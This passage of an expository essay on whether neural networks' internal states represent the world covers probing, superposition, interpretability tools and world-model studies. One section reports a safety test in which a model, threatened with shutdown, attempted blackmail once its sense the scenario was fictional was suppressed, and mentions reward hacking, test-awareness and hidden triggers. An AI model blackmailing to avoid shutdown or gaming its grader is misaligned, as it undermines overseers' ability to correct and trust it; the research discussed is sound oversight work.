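| Training included no cows at night, and the network draws a horse | No error | Unclear | Error |
| Later layers notice the horns, and the network draws a cow | No error | Probably no error | No error |
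| Training wrongly paired cows at night with daylight pictures of horses, and the network draws a horse | No error | No error | Error |

The third row shows why a state shouldn't be judged in isolation. A state that looks like a faulty horse detector may be one part of a process that usually identifies the animal correctly. The error could also come from the method used to find the state. If a researcher's tool picks out a slightly wrong direction in the activations, that direction may respond to cows even though the network's own horse state doesn't.

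In the last row, the state did exactly what training rewarded, but the picture will mislead anyone who relies on it. The verdict based on predictions is more useful for deciding whether to trust the network. Selected function better explains why the network has the state, and it gives a reason to correct the training pictures.

The account based on predictions still needs an explanation of what makes something a prediction of brown fur. If it counts as one because it leads to further predictions, the explanation never ends. With the photograph network, the explanation can end at the output, because we can compare a drawn horse with the animal in the field. A language model outputs probabilities for the next piece of text, so checking its output most directly tests whether a state is right about text. To test whether the state is right about horses, a researcher would need tasks in which the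 model's answers depend on horses themselves, not only on what people write about them.

### Is the third criterion necessary?

Some philosophers leave misrepresentation out of the requirements. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for its purposes. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. Yetman rejects this reason because, in his view, neither explains anything alone. The delivery robot example supports him, since if someone reverses the steering, a correct map leads to failure and a reversed map leads to success.

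That may be a good reason not to require misrepresentation before calling something a representation. But calling a state reliable makes sense only if being right differs from being wrong. Without some account of error, the horse state would be perfectly reliable whatever activated it, because if a cow did, we could extend the state's meaning to include that cow.

Once the content is fixed as "horse", one can measure how often the state is right, but the result depends on the test conditions. In the test set of 1,000 images, the state was active 215 times, and 200 of those (93%) were for horses. Suppose a farmer points a camera at a dark field with 20 horses and 80 cows. If the state behaves as before, it will be active for all 20 horses and about 60 of the cows, so only a quarter of its activations will be right. A claim that a state is reliable must therefore state the conditions in which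 it holds, just as a claim that it is accurate must state a degree and purpose.

### How a passive mirror would do

A layer that passes on every pixel unchanged, like a passive mirror, easily meets the information criterion. It contains all the information in the photograph, including whether it shows a horse, though a probe might have to be very powerful to extract that.

The same layer fails the criterion of use unless something reads it. A defender of the mirror view can reply that another part of the system may read the copy and use it to select an action. The copy would then meet the criterion, but because of what it does in the system, as the causal-role view holds.

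A passive mirror most clearly fails the misrepresentation criterion. Even a distorted reflection has no content that could be false, because it is just what that scene produces in that mirror. Wing mirrors on many cars curve outwards, which makes other cars look smaller and farther away. A new driver who takes the image at face value will think that a car 20 metres behind is 30 metres away, while an experienced driver who sees the same image judges the distance correctly.

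## Must a representation be readable to be trusted?

An experienced driver judges distance correctly from an image that would mislead someone else. Similarly, the later layers of a network can get correct information from activations that no person can read. So a representation doesn't have to be readable to be accurate, but someone deciding whether to trust the network may still need to read it.

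Encryption is an extreme case of representations that are hard to read but still give correct answers. Suppose a program stores each whole number below 33 by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder. It stores 2 as 8, and it stores 4 as 31, because 4³ is 64. To multiply 2 by 4, it multiplies the stored numbers, 8 × 31 = 248, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 17. This is the correct answer in encrypted form, because 8³ = 512 also leaves a remainder of 17. Hardly anyone could tell from 8, 31 and 17 that the program had multiplied 2 by 4, but anyone who knows the decoding rule (raise 17 to the seventh power, divide by 33 and keep the remainder) can recover the 8. Calculating with encrypted data in this way is called homomorphic encryption. Lampinen and colleagues use it in their 2025 paper to illustrate how little people may be able to learn about what a system computes from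 its representations.

Training doesn't encrypt a network's activations, but it doesn't usually reward the network for making them readable either.

### Overlapping directions

Superposition makes activations hard to read because the directions of different features overlap. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles to each other. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same.

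Suppose the direction for "horse" has a cosine of 0.3 with each of the directions for "saddle", "stable" and "hay", and a researcher counts any reading above 0.5 along the horse direction as a horse. If a picture shows only hay, and "hay" is active at strength 1, the horse reading is 0.3, and the researcher correctly concludes that there is no horse. If the picture shows a saddle, a stable and hay but no horse, and all three features are active at strength 1, the reading is 0.9, and the researcher wrongly concludes that there is a horse. Overlap can also hide a feature. If the three cosines were −0.3, the same three features would reduce the reading for a real horse from 1 to 0.1.

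These errors are rare if few features are active at once. If each of the three neighbours is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. With a hundred such neighbours, this happens on 26% of inputs. Real features aren't independent, though. Saddles, stables and hay tend to appear together, so false alarms would be more common than this calculation suggests.

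Whether the network itself makes a mistake depends on how its later layers read the activations. If they use the same threshold as the researcher, they will also detect a horse in the empty stable. But they may correct for the overlap, like the controller that subtracts 2 degrees. If only "horse" and "hay" overlap, hay alone gives readings of 0.3 for "horse" and 1 for "hay", and subtracting 0.3 times the "hay" reading from the "horse" reading leaves zero. No fixed formula of this kind can separate every combination when features outnumber dimensions, but later layers can often still separate them when only a few features are active. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare this to compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has parts. So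 a false alarm on a researcher's probe may be the probe's error alone, although overlap seems to have caused real errors in a navigation model described in the next section.

### Easy features and hard ones

Representation bias can also make a feature hard to find, because a network may compute the feature well but encode it weakly. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) measured this bias in several kinds of network.

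Their simplest network received a list of 32 zeros and ones and learned one easy and one hard feature. The easy feature was the value of one particular input. The hard feature was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The remaining 27 inputs were irrelevant. No single input reveals anything about the hard feature, because changing any one of the four reverses the answer. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, long before the hard one.

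Lampinen and colleagues then tried to predict the activations in the layer just before the output from the value of each feature alone. The share of the variance that a feature explains is

R² = 1 − (variance left unexplained) / (total variance)

The figures of over 50% for the easy feature and about 5% for the hard one come from this measure. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, and it grew most while the network was learning the hard one.

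A made-up layer with two neurons shows how such a gap can exist without any loss of accuracy. The first neuron outputs 3 if the easy feature is present and −3 if it is absent. The second outputs 1 or −1 for the hard feature. If each feature is present half the time, independently of the other, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total and the hard one 10%. The output layer can still classify both features correctly, because it needs only the sign of each neuron. The difference in strength would matter if something disturbed the layer, since an error of 2 could flip the sign of the second neuron but not the first.

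A researcher who judged importance by variance would misunderstand this layer. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most, and researchers often use it to plot activations in two dimensions. In the two-neuron layer, the first component is the easy feature. In the trained network, a plot of the first two components showed two clear clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature had almost no visible effect. Someone who saw only the plot would think the network was doing something much simpler than it was. Looking at single neurons would not have helped much, because most responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one.

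Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by their tables of similarities between inputs, as Huh and colleagues did with vision and language models. In the two-neuron layer, two inputs that share only the easy feature's value have a similarity of 9 − 1 = 8, and two that share only the hard feature's value have a similarity of −9 + 1 = −8. Over many random pairs, these similarities correlate at 0.99 with those in a layer that encodes only the easy feature, and at 0.11 with those in a layer that encodes only the hard one.

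The trained networks behaved much the same way. A network that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar even to each other. When Lampinen and colleagues compared networks trained on several tasks, those trained only on hard tasks looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

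Regression has the same problem. Researchers use it to predict one system's activity from another's, such as a brain's from a network's, and judge the result by the share of variance it explains. A model of the two-neuron layer that left out the hard feature would explain 90% of the variance but miss half of what the layer computes. Two brains might also compute the same feature but represent it in incompatible ways. A model could then leave out that feature and still predict one person's brain activity as well as another person's brain does, which neuroscientists often treat as the best score a model could get.

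This is also a reason for caution about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Networks that represent easy features similarly could get high similarity scores even if they differed in the harder features they compute. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that something like this may explain why AI models with quite different architectures match brain recordings about equally well.

The researchers found two main causes of the gap. One is the order in which a network learns the features. Training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other is that a network can encode a hard feature in several ways, which leave different patterns of activity. For example, to work out whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it can compute "at least one" and "not both", or "X without Y" and "Y without X". When the researchers counted all activity that depended on the four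 relevant inputs, in whatever form, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but stayed large in networks that had learned both features at once. Features were also stronger if they were more common in the training data or if a transformer had to report them earlier in its output. The biases appeared in several kinds of network, although some combinations of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed them.

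The strength of a signal depends partly on how training happened to go. When Lampinen and colleagues intervened on the features in some of their networks, the networks' answers changed. But researchers need a candidate feature before they can intervene, and the usual ways of finding candidates favour strong signals.

The experiments leave open whether brains have similar biases. Lampinen and colleagues question whether "bias" is the right word, since easy and hard features require different computations. They also chose the features themselves and made them statistically independent, so their results can't show how many weak but important features a large language model contains.

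### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two tools that turn a language model's activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two further language models, which start out as copies of the model they are studying. One, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training works like this:

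1. Run the original model on some text and record its activations h at one position in a middle or late layer.
2. Insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer writes a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only these paragraphs to the reconstructor, which produces its own estimate ĥ.
4. Measure the squared distance between h and ĥ. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that keep it small.

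The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (variance of h around its mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even to be in English. If the verbalizer always wrote "giraffe" where the activation encoded "rabbit", and the reconstructor learned to translate it back, the score would not fall. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce this risk by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and by penalising the verbalizer for drifting too far from ordinary language. Without the summaries, some early runs ended in garbled text while the score kept rising. But the prompt for the summaries asked Opus to imagine what a language model would be "thinking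 about" at the end of a text, so the verbalizer may have learned Opus's guesses about how models think.

The researchers tested for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the information doesn't seem to depend on odd choices of wording. This is good evidence against many codes, but a code that replaces one word with another, such as "rabbit" with "giraffe", would survive translation.

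A better test is to check the descriptions against facts that the activations should contain. The researchers did this in five settings, and the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they studied. For example, the descriptions revealed a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so these tests show that the descriptions improve, but not that they reveal anything one couldn't learn from the text.

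The descriptions also contain many false claims. When the original model read a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable than those that appeared only once. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. Readers can check these claims against the passage, but they have no such text for checking a claim that the model is planning to deceive someone.

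The scoring rule also does little to reward the verbalizer for mentioning a feature that accounts for little variance, however much the network relies on it. In the two-neuron layer, a description that mentioned only the easy feature could score 0.9. And because the verbalizer is a capable language model, it could guess something that is likely in the context but absent from the activation. Some information may not be expressible in words at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden trigger for some behaviour, which other methods can detect but the model may be unable to describe.

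Interventions give some evidence that the descriptions match what the model represents. The researchers repeated the "grab it" couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and adjusted related words to match. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

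Another experiment is more convincing because the edit did not mention the answer. The model was told to give a random odd number, but its instructions also included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it mostly gave even ones. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activations to match, it gave odd numbers more often. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

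Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which developed the method, the models it was used on and the models that graded many of the results. The researchers have released their training code and versions for open models, so outsiders can run their own tests. People can also try these versions on the website Neuronpedia, but *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) presents this as a collaboration with Anthropic, so it isn't an independent check.

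### Words the model is ready to use

Anthropic's other tool starts from what an activation disposes the model to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. They make a tiny change to the activations at layer ℓ and position t in a text, and calculate its effect on the final layer at that position and every later one. They then average over positions and a thousand different texts:

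J = average of ∂h(final layer, position t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, position t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the weights the model uses to choose its next word, gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging across texts matters because an activation might lead to a word in one text for reasons that don't apply elsewhere.

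When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activations unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time. The model therefore seems to use the intermediate word to reach its answer.

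A single swap can affect many uses of a concept. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model answered three questions with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They usually failed where the original word had been weak in the lens, as with small numbers.

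Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that they can build from a few of these word directions. They compare it to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a small store of information that many processes in the brain can use. Typically about 25 word directions are active at once, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in a layer. To find out how much the J-space matters, the researchers split a concept's representation into its J-space part and the rest, and swapped each part separately.

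| Task | Share of variance in the J-space part | Success when swapping that part | Success when swapping the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has thought of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with an unstated step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the first task, success means the new item reached the model's top five answers, and in the second, that it became the top answer. Most of the 28% also seems to depend on the J-space, because the figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. As in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a feature's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance.

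Although 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, we shouldn't conclude, for the same reason, that 90% of the model's processing does. It is more informative to change the J-space and see what still works. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and "Bonjour" when asked for the word for "hello" in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when someone had inserted a French sentence.

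In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines were all roughly the same length. It broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Changing any numbers in the forties to numbers in the sixties had no effect on where it broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered "46". After the same change, it answered "65". So the model had accurate information about line length and used it correctly, but the lens showed that information only when the task required the model to put it into words.

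The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still classify the mood of a text, find an answer in a passage and do well on multiple-choice tests. But it failed almost all the questions with an unstated step, and it became worse at summarising and translating than a smaller Claude model. It did much better at mathematics when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

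Content outside the J-space may still be expressible in words. The lens covers only concepts with a one-word name, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions in a text that a model reads) shows up as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how words are related, so we can't tell from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" that the spider has eight legs. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers the lens shows almost nothing, either because there is nothing to show or because the method fails there.

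This is also Anthropic's study of its own models, but outsiders have begun to check it. Anthropic invited several commentaries, including one by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to the introduction to Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These checks support the method more than the results about Claude, whose weights are not public.

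### Checking what nobody can read

A representation can be accurate even if no one can read it. The encrypted 17 is the right answer whether or not anyone has the key, and Claude's record of line length works without appearing in the lens.

Overseers can sometimes have good reason to trust a representation they can't read, because people often check instruments without understanding what happens inside them. Hospital laboratory staff, for example, test a blood analyser with samples whose contents they already know. Researchers can likewise test a network on cases with known answers. They can also use interchange interventions to check whether a state has the effects that a hypothesis predicts, as long as the map from activations to variables is simple enough.

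Reading is most useful when a system behaves differently during tests. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never tried to blackmail him in 180 runs, but the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while it was reading the emails. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about thirty such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Removing so many directions may have disturbed the model in other ways, and it still declined in most runs, usually on ethical grounds. Even so, someone who knew only the original results would have been too confident about how the model would behave when it took a situation to be real.

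The overseer also has to consider whether the readout is accurate, since a description of an activation is itself a representation and can be wrong. Asking the model directly is no more reliable. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers bore little relation to the method it used.

The best way to check a description of a model's representations is to find evidence elsewhere. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had inferred, from very slight evidence, that the user's first language was Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions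 helped them decide where to look, and the examples they found gave them a reason to believe the descriptions.

Showing that something is absent is harder. In another test, the researchers studied a model that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Descriptions of one layer mentioned those flaws as a known phenomenon, but descriptions of a later layer mentioned particular habits that resulted from the flaws and not the flaws themselves. An overseer who had read only the later descriptions would have missed the cause. Gurnee and colleagues likewise warn that a bad habit might become so automatic that it no longer involves the J-space, much as Claude breaks lines without any number appearing in the lens. A suspicious readout is therefore a good reason to investigate a model, but an innocent one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

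## Do language models' internal states track the world?

Researchers can check a readout of a model's activations most easily when they know the facts it should match. They can work out where every piece is in a board game from the list of moves, consult a city's street map, or look up the year most historical figures died. It is much less clear which facts an internal state representing "desperate" should match.

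### A board of "mine" and "yours"

In Othello, two players take turns putting discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. To follow a game from a list of moves, a reader has to keep track of discs that may flip many times.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a sequence of square names, such as A4, and learned to predict a legal next move. It was given no rules and no information about a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. It hadn't just memorised games, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had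 an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than linear probes on an untrained copy of the network. A slightly larger, nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained copy. So the activations encoded the state of the board, but apparently in a complicated form.

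The model represented the board linearly, but researchers had probed for whether each disc was black or white, which was the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the best layer, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar accuracy of 99.5%.

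The difference follows from simple algebra. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let p be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour is then m × p, where 1 means black. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, a × m + b × p. This sum is a + b or −(a + b) for black discs, and a − b or −(a − b) for white discs. Both pairs of values average zero, so no threshold can put all the black discs on one side and all the white discs on the other. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by p, but then the probe itself does part of the computation.

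Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" isn't neutral, because every label switches when the turn passes, even though most of the discs haven't changed. But no information is lost, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out the colours. The labels also suit the task. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between one's own, so a single rule covers both players, whereas a network that used black and white would need a separate rule for each.

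The network's activations also carry the information about whose turn it is, so one could build a neutral picture of the board from them. That doesn't show that the network itself has such a picture, as a defender of the mirror view might argue. To find out which form the network uses, Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" to the activations for a square that held an opponent's disc. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal ones it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. When they used the "empty" direction to remove a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

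Such edits also show what it means for this network to be wrong. The altered board doesn't match the actual game, and the network predicts moves that would be legal only on the altered board. In the earlier experiments by Li and colleagues, this worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network can't have been recalling positions from its training.

The internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about move 30, the network often arrives at the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes get all 64 squares right. It may be using a shortcut, because almost any empty square is legal late in a game. But editing the internal board in late positions changed the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

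In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy by an unsupervised method and found that the models had very similar board features, so the original result evidently didn't depend on one small network.

### Places and dates

A board has only 64 squares, while people write about the entire world, and most language models have learned about it largely from text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for geography and history in Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran the names of places and people through the models, recorded the activations A at the end of each name, and chose the linear probe W that minimised

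‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where Y contains the true coordinates or dates. The second term is a form of weight decay. On names that the probes had not been fitted to, they explained 88–91% of the variance in the coordinates of places around the world, and 79–84% of the variance in when historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence that the models had learned coherent representations of the real world, not just a large collection of superficial statistics.

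Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are much simpler than a language model. Caliskan and colleagues found the link between occupations and gender in the same kind of vectors. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe to about 39,600 places and 37,500 people from the original study. The probes explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% of the variance in year of death, although no network had processed the names.

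The vectors contain geographic information because people write differently about different places. The names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and the names of western places to those of American universities such as Purdue. The vector for "dengue" is closer to those of places farther south. These words indicate location indirectly, because places that share a language, a climate and institutions are often in the same part of the globe.

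Some of Llama-2's advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to. An average of word vectors can't distinguish two towns with the same name, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. The table covers the places and people that have such a vector.

| Representation | Variance explained, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | Variance explained, year of death |
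|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 54% |
| Vector for the Wikipedia article | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 80% |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 77% / 81% | 1,192 km | 74% |
| Llama-2-7B | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 82% |

The article vectors match Pythia in variance explained, but their typical error is twice as large. The two measures can differ because explained variance depends on squared errors, so predicting a few places on the wrong continent can offset precise predictions for many others.

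Llama-2's advantage lies mostly in getting the country or century right. Barenholtz compared Llama-2's probe with a predictor that receives only a place's true country and always gives that country's average coordinates. This predictor explains 96–97% of the variance, more than the probe does. For year of death, a predictor that receives only the century explains almost all of the variance. Within countries, the probe's predictions for Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true latitudes, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. Within centuries, the correlations for year of death were 0.12 and 0.05.

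However, these low correlations probably understate what the activations contain. Getting the country right reduces a probe's total error the most, so a probe fitted to minimise that error may miss finer differences. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that a place's country could predict, and fitted a new probe to the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what the static vectors could predict. Llama-2's activations therefore seem to contain some finer geographical information that simple word associations don't supply, though a probe fitted to the whole world captures little of it.

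A map should also let a probe locate places in regions it wasn't trained on. Barenholtz left out each continent in turn, and every representation then did worse than a constant guess. When the probe for Llama-2 was trained without any American places, it typically misplaced their longitude by about 150 degrees. The test is hard because the probe has to extend a straight line far beyond its data, but the probe should have passed if one direction in the activations recorded longitude the same way everywhere.

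Barenholtz claims only that accurate decoding, even for new names, cannot by itself distinguish a model of the world from associations between words. He does not claim that language models lack world models. He also doesn't present the article vectors as a fair comparison with Llama-2, since they come with the identity of each place, which Llama-2 has to work out from the name. The largest language model he tested was Llama-2-7B, far smaller than today's leading models, and he left out Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places within the United States and New York. His comparison does not cover interventions like those on Othello-GPT.

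Associations can also be accurate. If a static vector places Lyon in France because of the words that appear near "Lyon", it has still captured a fact about Lyon. The dispute is about how much structure a model has beyond such associations, and whether the model uses it.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for finer structure in Llama-2-7B by fitting curves, not just straight lines, to the activations for about 17,000 places in the mainland United States and 29,500 songs, books and films released between 1950 and 2020. Sorting by country can't help with places in a single country, and sorting by century can't help much with works from such a short period. But writing about Texas or the 1980s has its own distinctive vocabulary, so testing static vectors on the same data would be useful.

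Averaging the word vectors in a sentence discards word order, so it can't distinguish "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, included such pairs in a study of how models distinguish probable events (chilling a drink with ice) from improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and meaningless ones (with yesterday). They averaged the differences in activations between pairs of sentences from two categories, then used the resulting direction to classify new pairs. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as comparing the model's probabilities for the sentences, and sometimes much better. So the activations contain information about what can happen in the world beyond how likely a text is. The evidence that models use these directions is still preliminary.

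### Good routes and a bad map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or south-west. Researchers can check every step against the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some random variation, and a third from random walks.

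All three models did well on the usual tests. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they generated for new trips were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest. Linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting a legal next move is too easy a test of whether a model tracks the board. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that has no information about the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are so rarely full.

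Vafa and colleagues based stricter tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem about formal languages, which implies that different situations must differ in which sequences of moves can follow them. In their compression test, two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so a model with the right map should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk model passed for only half of the situations they tried, and the other two models did far worse. In a second test, where the routes led to different situations, the random-walk model almost always told them apart.

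The researchers also generated thousands of routes with the random-walk model and drew a map that would make those routes possible. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The model's occasional illegal moves were not just random errors, because when the researchers added random errors at the same rate to routes from the true map, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

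Some models failed in practice when they were forced to take detours. At each move, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it had rated lowest. With a 1% chance of replacement at each move, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%. At 75%, it fell to zero, while the random-walk model still managed 51%. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a model trained on random games handled detours almost perfectly but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

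### Inside the taxi model

The routes might be bad because the model's map is bad or because the model uses a good map badly. To find out which, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations across rides when the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average. By finding which of these vectors most closely matched the model's activations, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

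They tested whether the model uses these vectors by "teleporting" the taxi:

1. Choose two intersections, X and T, that are each one move from the destination but need different moves to reach it.
2. Bring the taxi to X.
3. Subtract the vector for X from the activations and add the vector for T.
4. Check whether the model now makes the move that leads from T to the destination.

It did so in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections and 0% when they made no edit.

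To test whether the model also represents streets, researchers added an intersection's vector, gave the model a move, and looked for the intersection whose vector grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. This is evidence of a world model in the fuller sense, because it concerns how the taxi's position changes when it moves.

The model uses the map to determine which moves are legal. To choose among them, it uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a state that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they removed the compass, the moves stayed legal, but the model became much worse at reaching distant destinations. When they set the compass to north or south, the taxi went that way.

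Neither the compass nor the map is neutral. The compass depends on where the taxi is and where it is supposed to go. On the map, two intersections tend to have similar vectors if the same turns are legal at both, and this matters more than how close they are in Manhattan. This distorts distances but limits the damage from mistakes. If the model confuses one intersection with another that allows the same turns, its next move will still be legal, and its record of recent positions can help it recover.

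The confusions happen because of superposition. The average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, a cosine of about 0.67. If the correct intersection is active at a strength of 10, its neighbour therefore reads 6.7 without any other activity, and a disturbance of just over 3.3 can make the neighbour look stronger. If the correct signal drops to 4, a disturbance of 1.4 is enough.

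In the trained model, the signal was weakest when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the model's usual data, but 5.4% of the data in a version of the test that produced the impossible map. In that test, 8.5% of rides included illegal moves, but this fell to 2.7% when Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the vector for the correct intersection. On rides with detours, the same change raised the success rate from 63% to 72%, so 28% still failed.

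Vafa and colleagues' compression test also seems to have detected these errors rather than confusion about where two routes had ended. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The activations identified that intersection correctly in every case, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors came later, as the model followed the long continuations.

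The studies measure different things. Vafa and colleagues count a model as having the true map only if it accepts exactly the routes that the map allows. A model could fail this test because of its stored map, its record of its position or how it chooses moves, and Beckmann and colleagues test these parts separately. If a delivery robot has a perfect map but has lost track of which room it is in, its trips will look like those of a robot with a bad map. An engineer who wants to repair the robot will care which part failed, though someone who only wants a parcel delivered may not.

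The good map also belongs only to models trained on random walks:

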